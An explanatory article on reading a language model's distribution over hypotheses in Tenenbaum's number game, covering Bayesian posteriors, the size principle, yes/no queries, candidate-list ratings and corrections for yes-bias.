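# Reading a language model's probability distribution over hypotheses: yes/no queries, rated candidate lists and self-generated hypotheses

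## What it means to read a distribution over hypotheses from a model

A language model that has seen a few examples of a hidden rule can usually name a rule that fits them. Other rules normally fit the same examples, and the model's answers to further questions may suggest that those carry some weight too. Reading a distribution over hypotheses means estimating from the answers how much weight each rule carries. A hypothesis is a candidate for the hidden rule, such as "powers of 2", and its extension is the set of cases it covers. "Even numbers" and "multiples of 2" have the same extension, so they count as one hypothesis.

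The simplest procedure, asking the model for the rule, gives its top hypothesis but not how far ahead that hypothesis is or which one comes second. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) described four invented classes of protein to the open-weight model Gemma-4-31B-it, told it that all four were equally likely at the start, and gave it one laboratory measurement. The correct probability was 0.967 for the leading class and 0.033 for the runner-up. With its written-out reasoning switched off, the model ranked the two classes correctly but gave them 0.643 and 0.357. With reasoning on, it matched the correct figures to three decimals. Asking only for the most likely class would have produced the same answer both times, and would not have shown how much less probability the model gave that class with reasoning off.

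### The number game

Checking whether a reported distribution is right requires a task in which the right distribution can be worked out. Most work on this question uses the number game. Tenenbaum's MIT doctoral thesis, *A Bayesian framework for concept learning* (1999), begins with the game to illustrate how people learn a concept from a handful of positive examples. His short paper from the same year, *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning*, sets out the version that later studies follow. The learner imagines a small computer program that accepts some of the numbers from 1 to 100 and rejects the rest, according to a simple concept. The learner sees a few randomly chosen numbers that the program accepts, and must judge which others it would accept.

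In the original experiment, eight people rated the probability that each of 30 test numbers belonged to the concept. After the single example 16, most test numbers got fairly similar ratings, with 8 a little above 9 and 17 a little above 87. After the examples 16, 8, 2 and 64, ratings were close to 1 for powers of two and close to 0 for other numbers. After 16, 23, 19 and 20, which fit no simple mathematical rule, ratings fell gradually with distance from the examples. The examples don't logically require these ratings, since "even numbers" and "powers of two except 32" also fit 16, 8, 2 and 64. An account of the task has to explain why nearly everyone drops those alternatives after four examples but is undecided after one.

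### Bayes' rule and the size principle

Tenenbaum's account takes four quantities. The prior, P(h), is the probability of hypothesis h before the learner sees any examples. The likelihood, P(X | h), is the probability of getting the observed examples X if h is the true rule. The posterior, P(h | X), is the probability of h after the examples, and Bayes' rule gives it from the other two:

P(h | X) = P(X | h) P(h) / Σ P(X | h′) P(h′)

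The denominator sums over every hypothesis h′ under consideration, so the posteriors add up to 1. They must, because exactly one hypothesis is the program's rule, even though a number can belong to several hypotheses. The fourth quantity is the posterior predictive probability, the probability that a new number y belongs to the concept. Each hypothesis either contains y or doesn't, so this probability is the sum of the posteriors of the hypotheses that contain y.

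The likelihood depends on how the examples came about. Under strong sampling, someone drew them at random from the concept itself. If the rule has |h| members, each draw lands on any given member with probability 1/|h|. With n independent draws the probabilities multiply:

P(X | h) = (1/|h|)ⁿ if h contains every example, and 0 otherwise

Tenenbaum's size principle says that a narrow rule makes its own examples more probable than a broad rule does, and that this advantage grows exponentially with the number of examples. For instance, "powers of 2", taken as the six numbers from 2 to 64, is much narrower than "even numbers", which has 50 members. One example that fits both rules is about 8 times as probable under the narrow one, two are about 69 times as probable, and four are nearly 5,000 times as probable. If the rule were "even numbers", it would be a suspicious coincidence for every number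 drawn to be a power of 2. *On Language Models’ Sensitivity to Suspicious Coincidences* (2025) is named after this effect and tests language models for it with human data from the number game.

Under weak sampling, someone picks the numbers without regard to the concept, perhaps at random from 1 to 100, and then labels each one as in or out. The chance of picking 8 and 16 is the same whatever the rule is, so every hypothesis that contains both numbers has the same likelihood, however many other numbers it contains. This common factor cancels in Bayes' rule. The examples can therefore rule hypotheses out, but they don't change the relative probabilities of those that remain.

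### A worked example

Suppose the examples are 8 and 16, and that only five rules are in play.

| Hypothesis | Size | Prior | Likelihood, strong sampling | Posterior, strong sampling | Posterior, weak sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even numbers | 50 | 0.3 | 1/2,500 | 0.016 | 0.3 |
| Powers of 2, from 2 to 64 | 6 | 0.2 | 1/36 | 0.744 | 0.2 |
| Multiples of 4 | 25 | 0.2 | 1/625 | 0.043 | 0.2 |
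| Multiples of 8 | 12 | 0.1 | 1/144 | 0.093 | 0.1 |
| The interval 5–20 | 16 | 0.2 | 1/256 | 0.105 | 0.2 |

For "powers of 2", prior times likelihood is 0.2 × 1/36, or about 0.00556. Dividing this by the sum of the same product over all five rows, about 0.00747, gives a posterior probability of 0.744. "Even numbers" ranks last despite having the highest prior.

The predictive probability of a number is the sum of the posterior probabilities of the rules that contain it. Every rule except the interval contains 32, so its probability is 0.895. The even numbers, the multiples of 4 and the interval contain 12, which gets 0.163. Only the interval contains 7, which gets 0.105. Under weak sampling the posterior equals the prior, because all five rules contain both examples, and the probability of 12 rises to 0.70. Changing only the assumption about where the examples came from should therefore change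 the learner's answer for 12 from "probably not" to "probably".

Adding 64 as a third example widens the difference between the two assumptions. It rules out the interval under both, but "powers of 2" rises to 0.927 under strong sampling and only from 0.2 to 0.25 under weak sampling, where it just gains its share of the interval's former probability. An experimenter who wants to score a model's answers against a correct posterior therefore has to decide which kind of sampling the prompt describes, and should state it in the prompt, because "Here are some numbers that fit the rule" is compatible with both.

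The example also shows what is lost by keeping only the best guess. A learner who kept only "powers of 2" would give 12 and 7 a probability of zero and would be certain of 32. Another learner might put 0.744 on "powers of 2" and the remaining 0.256 on "even numbers". This learner would name the same rule with the same confidence as the learner in the example, but would give 12 a probability of 0.256 and 7 a probability of zero. Asking these two learners for their best rule and their confidence in it would not tell them apart.

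Tenenbaum tested the full model and two simplified versions against people's ratings. One version replaced the size-based likelihood with a check of whether a hypothesis fits the examples, which amounts to weak sampling. The other kept the size principle but used only the hypothesis with the highest likelihood. The full model accounted for 91% of the variance in the ratings, the weak-sampling version for 74% and the single-rule version for 47%. The single-rule version did well when one narrow rule was much more likely than its competitors, as with 16, 8, 2 and 64, and badly everywhere else.

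### Where the correct posterior comes from

Five hypotheses keep the arithmetic short, but Tenenbaum's model has 5,083. Some are mathematical properties, such as odd, square and prime numbers, multiples and powers of small numbers, and numbers ending in a given digit. The rest are all the intervals of consecutive numbers between 1 and 100. The model divides half the prior probability equally among the mathematical hypotheses. It divides the other half among the intervals, giving more to medium-length intervals than to very short or very long ones. A computer can still do the sum exactly, which is the main reason to use the game as a test bed.

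After one example, the posterior can be very spread out. In the Gureckis Lab's *Bayesian Number Game*, an interactive version of the model, the most probable rule after the example 16 is "powers of 4", with a probability of only 0.33. "Powers of 2" follows with 0.16, then "squares" and "ending in 6" with 0.10 each. The number 4 still has a predictive probability of 0.67, because several of the most probable rules include it. A learner can therefore be fairly confident about a new case without being confident of any rule, and asking for the rule will not reveal this.

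"Correct" here means correct given a chosen prior and sampling assumption, and these choices affect the answer. Lake, Jagadish and Jiang (2026), in *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models*, tested Tenenbaum's model on a much larger set of human yes/no judgments, which Bigelow and Piantadosi had collected for 255 sets of examples. On 51 sets held back for testing, the model's probabilities had a correlation of 0.66 with the share of people answering yes, a moderate fit and well below what the eight original subjects would lead one to expect. After the examples 66 and 78, Tenenbaum's model assigns a probability of 0.53 to "multiples of 6", a rule that people largely miss or do not find compelling. A language model whose answers differ from the computed posterior may be updating badly, or it may be updating properly from a different prior. Filbry and colleagues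 avoid this ambiguity in their protein task by stating the prior in the prompt. In the number game, the language model normally supplies its own prior, so the two explanations have to be distinguished afterwards.

### Three readouts

A readout is a procedure that turns a model's answers into an estimated distribution over hypotheses. Three readouts are in use. In a posterior prediction query, the model must answer yes or no to whether a new case, such as the number 12, belongs to the concept. The pattern of answers over many cases limits which hypotheses could explain them. In candidate-list evaluation, the model rates its confidence in each hypothesis on a list written by the experimenter. With self-generated hypotheses, the model is given only the examples and writes down rules that might apply.

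If a model's answers all reflected one posterior, the three readouts would agree up to noise. Given the examples 8 and 16, a model following the strong-sampling column of the table would mostly reject 12, would rate "powers of 2" far above "even numbers" on a list, and would write "powers of 2" more often than any other hypothesis when generating its own. *Hypothesis generation and updating in large language models* (May 2026) examines whether real models are consistent in this way. It compares the three readouts in the number game, where the Bayesian posterior is available for comparison, and fits the parameters of a Bayesian model to the answers. It uses the term "evaluation–generation gap" for the difference between the hypotheses a model endorses on a list and those it writes itself from the same examples.

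Earlier comparisons had mostly relied on the first readout alone. Bazigaran and Sohn (2025), in *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, gave OpenAI's o1-mini Bigelow and Piantadosi's 255 example sets, asked about every number from 1 to 100, and repeated this ten times to get a rate of yes answers for each number. They compared these rates with the human ones and with Tenenbaum's model. Of the variants they tried, the single-rule version fit o1-mini best, although Tenenbaum had found that it fit people worst. Much of the improvement came from sets with one example, where o1-mini rarely accepted any number except the example itself. A pure size principle gives the same result, because the smallest interval containing 43 is 43 alone.

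The result raises the possibility that a model holds one hypothesis at a time and has no distribution worth reading. A trial in the more recent *CogGym* (2026), a comparison of human and machine cognition, points the same way. The examples were 15, 39 and 35. Only 18% of the 11 people asked thought that 41 was likely to come next, while in every run of every model the answer was yes and the stated reason was that all the numbers are odd. The people seem to have hedged between "odd numbers" and something like "numbers in the teens and thirties". The trial comes from a selection of severe disagreements, so it does not indicate how often this happens.

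Yes/no answers alone don't determine the distribution behind them. A model with all its weight on "odd numbers" would answer yes ten times out of ten when asked about 41. So would a model with 0.6 on rules that contain 41, if it answered yes whenever the probability passed one half. This is a good reason to want a second and a third readout.

### What "belief" means here

To say that a model "believes" the rule is probably "powers of 2" is convenient shorthand for a pattern in its answers that a probability distribution summarises well. It does not imply that the model experiences conviction or doubt. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) recommends Bayesian models as simple descriptions of the inferences a language model draws and the prior those inferences imply, and notes that departures from the description can also be informative. *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026) goes further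 and treats belief as a hidden variable. It gives each competing hypothesis about the structure behind a text a starting level of scepticism, higher for more complex hypotheses, and estimates these levels from how the model's accuracy changes as the context grows.

A good fit of this kind is evidence about a system's behaviour, but it provides little evidence about the mechanism. Lake and colleagues trained a small neural network on 100,000 synthetic rounds of the number game, with examples and answers generated from Tenenbaum's model. On new example sets, the network's predictions correlated with the exact Bayesian ones at 0.997. Yet it goes from examples and question to answer in a single pass, without going through the 5,000 rules one by one and summing over them.

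A model's answers can also contradict one another, in which case they don't form a probability distribution, and averaging them does not fix this. Filbry and colleagues check for contradictions with Dutch books, sets of bets that guarantee a loss to anyone who accepts them at their own stated odds. Suppose exactly one of two outcomes must happen, and a model gives 0.6 to one and 0.5 to the other. A bettor using those probabilities would pay 1.10 for a pair of tickets, one on each outcome, that together return exactly 1. Filbry and colleagues hold that a model's numbers can be interpreted as a posterior only if they pass such checks. They run the checks both with each question in a separate chat and with all the questions in one chat. The single-chat version is the weaker test, because a model that can see its earlier answers may make the later ones consistent with them.

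## Asking yes or no about new cases

A posterior prediction query gives the model the examples and one new number, without mentioning a rule. The experimenter chooses the numbers to ask about, words the question, and asks it about each number in a fresh context. The experimenter then turns the yes/no replies into a probability of yes for each number and solves for the weights on rules.

### Choosing the numbers and wording the question

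Asking about a number is informative only if some candidate rules contain it and others don't. In the worked example, all five rules contain 8 and 16, so asking about those two reveals nothing about the weights. Both 7 and 32 separate the interval from the other four rules, and a consistent model's probability for 32 is 1 minus its probability for 7. Asking about both is a useful check of consistency but adds no new information about the weights. The five numbers below are enough to tell all five rules apart.

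| Number | Even numbers | Powers of 2 | Multiples of 4 | Multiples of 8 | Interval 5–20 | Correct probability of yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | no | no | no | no | yes | 0.105 |
| 50 | yes | no | no | no | no | 0.016 |
| 12 | yes | no | yes | no | yes | 0.163 |
| 24 | yes | no | yes | yes | no | 0.152 |
| 2 | yes | yes | no | no | no | 0.760 |

A prompt for the number 12 could read: "A computer program accepts some of the whole numbers from 1 to 100, according to a simple rule. Someone drew two numbers at random from those it accepts: 8 and 16. Does the program accept 12? Reply with only Yes or No."

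The second sentence of this prompt specifies strong sampling. To specify weak sampling, it could instead state that someone picked 8 and 16 without knowing the rule and that the program accepted both. The correct probability for 12 would then be 0.70.

The last sentence of the prompt makes scoring easier. *On Language Models’ Sensitivity to Suspicious Coincidences* searches freer replies for phrases such as "yes", "i think it will also produce" and "likely", counting the last only where "unlikely" does not appear. Rules like this misclassify some ordinary sentences. A reply that 12 is "not likely" to belong would count as a yes, because it contains "likely" and not "unlikely".

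One-word replies cause a different problem with models that reason before answering. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, put yes/no questions to 106 language models and at first limited each reply to 512 tokens, the word-sized pieces in which a model writes. Reasoning models reached that limit before answering, so Parikh raised it to 8,192 for them and for all models added later. Scoring the unfinished replies as "no" would have wrongly counted them as disbelief.

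Each number needs a fresh context. If the experimenter asks about 24 in a context where the model has already answered "yes" to 12, the model may treat 12 as a third example. The experimenter would then be measuring a posterior given different evidence.

Less familiar example sets are also safer, because a model may have seen the well-known ones in its training data. *The Motivation and Methods for Machine Psychology* (2026), a chapter by Yax and Palminteri on testing language models with the behavioural methods of psychology, lists this contamination among the problems a task designer has to deal with. The number game is more exposed to it than most tasks, because Tenenbaum's example sets and people's ratings for them have been in print since 1999. A model may have learned from the literature that 16, 8, 2 and 64 mean "powers of two".

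### Two ways to get a probability of yes

If the provider exposes token probabilities, the experimenter can read the probability of each possible first token of the model's reply. Suppose "Yes" has a probability of 0.13, "No" has 0.67, and the remaining 0.20 is spread over other openings such as "It" and "Based". Dividing 0.13 by 0.80, the total for "Yes" and "No", gives a probability of yes of about 0.16. Before dividing, the experimenter should add together the probabilities of tokens that differ only in capitalization or a leading space, such as "Yes" and " yes".

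This renormalisation can hide the fact that the model was unlikely to answer "Yes" or "No" at all. If "Yes" has probability 0.002 and "No" has 0.001, the formula returns 0.67, even though the model would write something else 99.7% of the time. The experimenter should therefore report the combined probability of "Yes" and "No" next to the result, and change the prompt if that probability is small.

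The alternative is to ask the same question many times in separate contexts and count the replies. This works with any model that returns text, but it is noisy. The standard error of a yes rate, its typical distance from the true probability p, is √(p(1 − p)/n) for n repeats. For the number 12, with a true probability of 0.163, the standard error is about 0.12 with 10 repeats and about 0.04 with 100. Ten repeats are close to useless here, since about one in six sets of ten replies would contain no yes.

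The yes rate over repeated queries also depends on the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each token. At temperature 1, the model picks "Yes" as often as its token probability indicates, so for one-word replies the two methods estimate the same quantity. A temperature of 0.5 squares the odds of "Yes" against "No", which changes a probability of 0.163 to 0.037 and one of 0.760 to 0.909. At temperature 0, the model always gives the likelier answer. Parikh sampled at temperature 1, which is necessary for interpreting a yes rate as a probability.

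For one-word replies, reading token probabilities, when they are available, is much better than sampling repeated answers, because a single call replaces hundreds. If the model writes out its reasoning first, however, the probability of the final token depends on that particular reasoning, and averaging over other lines of reasoning requires repeated calls.

The number that either method produces may not be the model's degree of confidence in any wider sense. *Implicit Probabilistic Reasoning Does Not Reflect Explicit Answers in Large Language Models* compares two ways of testing the same knowledge of probabilities. Models did well when they picked the right probability in a multiple-choice question. But when the same problem appeared as a text to complete, their next-token probabilities were often far from the true chances of each outcome. For instance, earlier events that had no bearing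 on the outcome shifted these probabilities. Filbry and colleagues use both stated probabilities and token probabilities, but the multiple-choice comparison suggests that the two are not interchangeable.

### When the model always gives the likelier answer

Counting repeats assumes that a model with a probability of 0.163 for the number 12 will answer "yes" about 16% of the time. But the prompt asks whether the program accepts 12, and if both kinds of error are equally bad, the best answer at 0.163 is always "no". A model that answers "yes" only when its probability exceeds 0.5 is therefore following the instructions sensibly. Its yes rate for 12 will be 0 whether its probability is 0.01 or 0.49, and more repeats won't distinguish the two.

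In the running example, this policy gives yes rates of 0 for 7, 50, 12 and 24, and a rate of 1 for 2. The only weights on the five rules that fit these rates are 1 for "powers of 2" and 0 for the other four. The answers look consistent, and the experimenter cannot tell from them that the model had spread a quarter of its probability over other rules. Such a policy could explain the finding that o1-mini's answers look like those of a learner with a single hypothesis.

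Token probabilities may preserve some of the information. If the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.002 for the number 12 and 0.00001 for 50, the probabilities still rank 12 above 50, although their values are wrong. The experimenter can check whether a given model behaves this way by asking questions with known odds. For instance, the prompt could state that someone rolled a fair die to choose the program's rule, "multiples of 3" on a one and "multiples of 5" on anything else, and then ask whether the program accepts 9. The correct probability is 1/6. A model that answers in proportion to its probabilities will have a yes rate near 0.17, and one that always gives the likelier answer will have a yes rate of 0. Several such questions, with probabilities from near 0 to near 1, show how the model converts probabilities into answers. The check is imperfect because a model may handle odds stated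 in the prompt differently from odds it has to infer from examples.

### From answers back to weights

If the probabilities of yes are accurate, each one is the sum of the weights of the rules that contain the number being asked about. The five numbers in the table therefore give five equations for five unknown weights, which we can solve by subtraction.

Only the interval contains 7, so its weight is 0.105. Only "even numbers" contains 50, so its weight is 0.016. The even numbers and the powers of 2 both contain 2, so the weight of "powers of 2" is 0.760 − 0.016 = 0.744. The even numbers, the multiples of 4 and the interval all contain 12, so the weight of "multiples of 4" is 0.163 − 0.016 − 0.105 = 0.042. The even numbers, the multiples of 4 and the multiples of 8 all contain 24, so the weight of "multiples of 8" is 0.152 − 0.016 − 0.042 = 0.094. These weights match the posterior probabilities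 from the worked example, apart from rounding in the third decimal.

The calculation did not assume that the weights add up to 1, so their sum can serve as a check. Here it is 1.001, again because of rounding. A sum well away from 1 can mean that the model gives weight to a rule outside the list. For example, if it put 0.1 on "the interval 2–24" and the remaining 0.9 on the five rules in their usual proportions, the recovered weights would add up to 1.2. But the check misses some absent rules. "The interval 5–16" contains 7 and 12 and none of the other three numbers, exactly like "the interval 5–20", so any weight on it would be credited to the longer interval without changing the sum. An experimenter who thought of this could ask about 18, which only the longer interval contains.

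Subtraction also accumulates noise. With 100 repeats for each number, the estimate for "powers of 2" is 0.744 with a standard error of about 0.045, which is good enough for most purposes. The estimate for "multiples of 8" is 0.093 with a standard error of 0.060, and the estimate for "multiples of 4" is 0.043 with a standard error of 0.050, so the data are too noisy to show that the model gives "multiples of 4" any weight. Reducing that last standard error to 0.01 would take about 2,500 repeats for each of the three numbers involved. Asking about more numbers helps because the experimenter can then fit non-negative weights to all the answers together. Even so, repeated yes/no answers are much better for measuring the leading rule than for ranking the ones behind it.

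### Different beliefs with identical answers

Even perfectly accurate answers to every such question cannot distinguish between some distributions. For example, a model might give a weight of 0.5 to each of two rules, "the interval 5–20" and "multiples of 8". Both rules contain 8 and 16, so these get a probability of 1. Numbers that only one rule contains, such as 12 and 24, get 0.5, and all others get 0.

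A second model is also undecided, but its two rules are "in the interval 5–20 or a multiple of 8" and "in the interval 5–20 and a multiple of 8". Both rules contain 8 and 16, so these numbers get a probability of 1. Numbers that meet only one of the two conditions, such as 12 and 24, fit the "or" rule but not the "and" rule, so they get 0.5. All other numbers get 0. The two models therefore give the same probabilities for all 100 numbers, although they have no hypothesis in common.

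The second model's "and" rule amounts to "just the examples", since its only members are 8 and 16. Its "or" rule is more contrived, and an analyst would probably leave it off the list. But the same ambiguity also arises between ordinary rules. A model split evenly between the intervals 5–20 and 3–30 gives the same answers as one split evenly between 3–20 and 5–30. The answers show how much weight falls on each lower end and each upper end, but not how the ends are paired.

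The answers often can't determine a unique set of weights, because there are more hypotheses than equations. After the examples 8 and 16, there are 98 other numbers to ask about, so the answers supply at most 98 useful equations, plus the requirement that the weights add up to 1. Tenenbaum's hypothesis space includes every interval between 1 and 100, and 680 of those intervals contain both examples. The weights for the five rules in the worked example have a unique solution only because the list is short and no rule's membership is a combination of the others'. For a longer list, the weights an analyst reports depend partly on assumptions about which rules are plausible, usually in the form of a prior.

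Questions about two numbers at once can separate some of these cases. For the model split between the interval and the multiples of 8, the probability of "yes" to "Does the program accept both 12 and 24?" is 0, because neither rule contains both numbers. For the model with the "or" and "and" rules, it is 0.5. However, the model must now combine two judgments, and may do so badly. At a minimum, its probability for the pair should not exceed its probability for either number alone. Filbry and colleagues test this condition, called monotonicity, among others, using sets of bets on future events such as a film's review score.

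The experimenter can also tell the model that the program accepts 12 and then ask about 24. The first model has to drop "multiples of 8", so its answer for 24 falls to 0, while the second has to drop "just the examples", so its answer rises to 1. The prompt should make clear that the experimenter chose 12 and the program only labelled it. Otherwise the model may treat 12 as a third random draw and also shift probability toward narrower rules.

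### The lean toward yes, and the wording that changes it

The errors considered so far are random. A model may also systematically favor "yes" or "no", and this bias may depend on how the question is phrased. Parikh's study is the broadest measurement of this bias. It asks each model about both options in 20 everyday decisions, such as what to name a cat or which job offer to take, with each option in a separate conversation. The model's preference for one option then cancels out, leaving its general tendency to agree.

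Parikh asked every question in three wordings. The first names only the option being asked about: "I'm deciding what to name my new cat. Is Luna the better choice?" The second lists both names before the same question, and the third asks "Should I go with Luna?" For each wording, Parikh also replaced the neutral question with a statement ending in "right?" or "maybe?". The percentages of yes answers, averaged over the models, were as follows.

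| Wording | Neutral question | "..., right?" | "..., maybe?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| One option named | 48 | 41 | 68 |
| Both options named | 31 | 29 | 59 |
| "Should I go with...?" | 71 | 54 | 75 |

Changing one word, from "right" to "maybe", raised agreement by 20 to 30 points. Changing the neutral question moved agreement from 31% to 71%, with the same decisions and options. Individual models varied much more than the averages suggest. When the prompt lists both names, at most one can be the better choice, so the yes rate over the two options should not exceed 50%. Claude Sonnet 5 reached 79%, while Claude Opus 4.8 never answered yes.

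The low figures need care because a "no" may be a refusal to choose. A reader who did not know which question had been asked checked 47 longer replies that opened with "no" and judged 24 of them to be refusals or "it depends". Parikh therefore draws conclusions only from yes rates. In the number game, a refusal scored as "no" would look like evidence for narrow rules.

Parikh found that adding "I've settled on Luna" before the question raised agreement in 105 of the 106 models, by 24 points on average. Such decisions have no right answer, so the results don't transfer directly to numbers. Few models that have seen 8 and 16 will probably accept 7 because of a friendly phrasing. The risk seems greatest for numbers like 12, where the evidence is divided, and the answers for those numbers are the ones that give information about the smaller weights. The safest approach is to ask the same neutral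 question for every number and every model, without hinting at the experimenter's own view.

An adjustment worked out on one model may not suit another. When the question named one option, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo agreed 4 points more often if the question ended in "right?" than if it was neutral, while the newer GPT-6.1 Sol agreed 28 points less often. Parikh saw the same reversal from older to newer releases in five of six model families. Each model's lean toward yes or no seems stable, at least over a few months. When Parikh repeated the neutral questions on 91 models, their ranking by yes rate barely changed (rank correlation 0.96).

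Parikh also replaced the words "yes" and "no" with the letters A and B, and varied which letter meant which. This removed much of the extra agreement that some models had shown with the tag "right?". For Microsoft's Phi-4 it fell from 24 points to 6, and for Qwen-2.5-72B from 16 to 0. Those models' extra agreement apparently came more from a habit of writing "yes" than from a tendency to side with the user. Nearly all the models that had resisted the tag still resisted it with letters. Swapping the labels is easy and would work just as well in the number game.

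### Correcting the answers with control questions

If the lean is steady, the experimenter can measure it and remove it. Control questions state the rule outright, for example "The program accepts exactly the multiples of 3", and then ask about numbers whose status is certain. The share of yes answers for non-members is the false-yes rate, f, and the share of no answers for members is the miss rate, m. A true probability p then appears as

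observed rate = p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f

With a false-yes rate of 10% and a miss rate of 2%, a true 0.163 appears as 0.163 × 0.98 + 0.837 × 0.10 = 0.243. Solving the formula for p gives the correction:

p = (observed rate − f) / (1 − f − m)

For the number 12 this is (0.243 − 0.10)/0.88, which recovers the original 0.163.

An error of 0.08 in one answer considerably distorts the recovered weights. With the same error rates, the observed values for 7, 50, 12, 24 and 2 are 0.192, 0.114, 0.243, 0.234 and 0.768. Subtraction then gives "even numbers" a weight of 0.114, seven times the true value, and "multiples of 4" a weight of about −0.06, which is impossible. "Powers of 2" falls from 0.744 to 0.654. False yeses most distort the weights of broad, improbable rules, because the evidence for those rules is an occasional yes to a number that no other rule would explain.

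Lake and colleagues use a simpler version of this formula for human participants. They assume that a person ignores the question on a fraction λ of trials and answers at random, which changes the probability of a yes from p to (1 − λ)p + λ/2. This treats false yeses and misses as equally common, so it describes inattention well but cannot represent a preference for "yes" or "no".

Asking the reverse question exposes such a preference without any control items. The model's probability that the program accepts 12 and its probability that the program rejects 12 should add up to 1. With the error rates above, the yes rates for the two questions are 0.243 and 0.837, which add up to 1.08. The excess of 0.08 is the false-yes rate minus the miss rate. Subtracting the second rate from 1 and averaging the result with the first gives 0.203, which is closer to 0.163 but still too high. Averaging removes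 the preference, but full correction still needs the control items because errors in both directions pull every answer toward 0.5, just as a λ of 0.12 would in the formula from Lake and colleagues.

The method's weak point is its assumption that error rates on easy questions also hold for hard ones. When the examples make it clear that the rule is "multiples of 3", a model is unlikely to accept 14, even if it is biased toward "yes". It may lean much further toward "yes" when the examples leave the answer open, as they did in Parikh's questions. Controls with certain answers are therefore likely to underestimate the bias. The die-roll questions are a better guide because their correct probabilities lie between 0 and 1, and they measure together the lean toward "yes" and the tendency to give the likelier answer.

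Control questions also test whether a model knows which numbers fit a rule. A model can give weight to "powers of 2" and still answer wrongly about 64 because it doesn't recognize 64 as one. *On Language Models’ Sensitivity to Suspicious Coincidences* reports how well each model knows each hypothesis in the number game. Researchers can use results like these to identify the rules for which a wrong answer is uninformative about the weights.

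### When the readout is worth its cost

The main advantage of yes/no questions about new cases is that the prompt names no hypothesis, so it cannot suggest a rule, such as "multiples of 8", that the model would never have generated itself. The model also doesn't have to put its rule into words. If it treats numbers near 8 and 16 as likely members without using a definite interval, its answers will show that, while a request for a named rule might not.

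However, this method takes many calls. With repeats, asking about the five numbers in the table takes 500 calls for a single pair of examples, and asking about all 98 unseen numbers takes 9,800. The comparison by Bazigaran and Sohn needed 255,000 answers from one model with only ten repeats per question. Reversed questions double the number of calls, and control questions add more. Where token probabilities are available, using them reduces the number of calls by a factor of 100.

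The second, more fundamental drawback is that the analyst still has to write a list of rules, because the answers are about numbers and can't be turned into weights on rules without one. Suppose a model has seen 8 and 16, then accepts 24, 32 and 40 but rejects 48 and everything else. Its rule might be "multiples of 8 up to 40". An analyst whose list has only the five rules from the worked example will fit the closest mixture of those five and report weights for rules the model never used. The poor fit at 48 is visible in the raw answers, so an analyst who publishes only the weights leaves out the only sign that the list was wrong.

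## Asking for confidence in each hypothesis on a fixed list

In candidate-list evaluation, the analyst includes the list of rules in the prompt and asks the model to rate each one, rather than using the list only to interpret yes/no answers. One call can cover the whole list, and the analyst has no equations to solve, but the ratings still have to be converted into probabilities.

### Building the list and writing the prompt

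The list should contain every rule the model might plausibly favor, once each, worded so that it is clear exactly what the rule covers. "Powers of 2", for instance, leaves it unclear whether 1, which is 2 to the power 0, is meant to be included. The appendix to *On Language Models’ Sensitivity to Suspicious Coincidences* is a useful template. For each number-game hypothesis, it gives the number of members between 1 and 100, a few of those members, and how many of the study's example sets fit the hypothesis. The experimenter needs the number of members to compute the correct posterior.

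For the running example, the prompt could open like the yes/no prompt, with the program and the two randomly drawn numbers. It could then continue: "Exactly one statement below describes the rule completely. For each statement, give the probability, from 0 to 100, that it is the right one." The list that follows would include statements such as "The program accepts exactly the even numbers" and end with "The program follows some other rule".

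The experimenter then decides whether the model rates the statements together or in separate calls. If the model rates them together, the experimenter can require the ratings to add up to a fixed total. In *BAS* (2026), which evaluates the confidence of language models, the model first writes several candidate answers to a question, then receives them as a list and assigns each a probability, with a total of exactly 1. *LLM-IDEA* (2026), which describes an AI agent that looks for scientific laws, allows the total to differ from 1 by up to 0.001.

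Requiring the ratings to add up to a fixed total makes the reply look like a distribution whether or not the model had one. Suppose a model would have given five mutually exclusive rules ratings that add up to 270. If it is told to make the total 100, it has to cut the ratings somehow, and the reply doesn't show how. It might write four numbers and give the fifth rule whatever is left. Rating each rule in a separate call avoids this and lets the total be used to check consistency, but it takes one call per rule, and the model no longer sees the competing rules. *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects* (2026) uses a method between these two, with 30 numbered claims in each call, a scale from 0 to 100 and no required total.

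The reply format should require a number for every hypothesis. *General Decision Models* (2026) requires each option to appear exactly once, including those with a probability of 0. Otherwise, an experimenter can't tell whether a missing hypothesis has a probability of 0 or was omitted by mistake.

The order of the items should also change from call to call. Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, cite earlier work in which language models' answers to survey questions depended on the order and labelling of the options. With five rules, the experimenter can move the top rule to the bottom after each call, so that five calls put every rule in every position once. If the top position adds 10 points to a rating, each rule's average then rises by 2 points, so the bonus no longer favors one rule. Averaging the ratings by position instead of by rule shows the size of the position effect.

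### What an item on the list means

The prompt above uses the wording "accepts exactly the even numbers" because the shorter item "even numbers" can be read in several reasonable ways, which lead to different ratings. In the worked example, the probability that the rule is exactly the even numbers is 0.016, which gives a rating of 2. The probability that the program accepts only even numbers is 0.895, since that is true under every rule except the interval 5–20, and this gives a rating of 90. If the item is read as a description of the examples, the rating is 100, because all of them are even.

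Ratings should add up to 100 only if each item states the whole rule, so that at most one item can be true. Several descriptions of the examples can be true at once. For example, 8 and 16 are both even, powers of 2, multiples of 4, multiples of 8, and between 5 and 20. A model that reads the items as descriptions of the examples should rate all five at 100. Dividing by the total would then give each rule 0.2, and the analyst would report that the model had no idea which rule was correct, when the model had only judged, correctly, that all five descriptions were true.

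Models mix up statements about the examples with statements about the rule. In the *CogGym* trial with three odd examples, the models treated the fact that all the examples were odd as if it established the rule.

Some lists rightly include hypotheses that can be true together. The 30 claims in *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects* are about how design choices in a machine-learning benchmark interact, such as one change having a larger effect when a certain component is present. Any number of these claims can be true at once. The prompt also tells the model to give a low number if it expects the opposite effect, so each rating covers both a claim and its reverse. Dividing such ratings by their total would therefore be a mistake.

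Nested rules can help check how a model has interpreted the list. Every multiple of 8 is a multiple of 4, and every multiple of 4 is even. As complete rules, these three have posteriors of 0.093, 0.043 and 0.016, which fall as the rules get broader. As claims that "the program accepts only numbers of this kind", they have probabilities of 0.093, 0.136 and 0.895, which rise. Rising ratings suggest a misreading but don't prove it, because a model that ignores the size of the rules and follows the priors in the table (0.1, 0.2 and 0.3) would also produce them.

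### From ratings to a distribution

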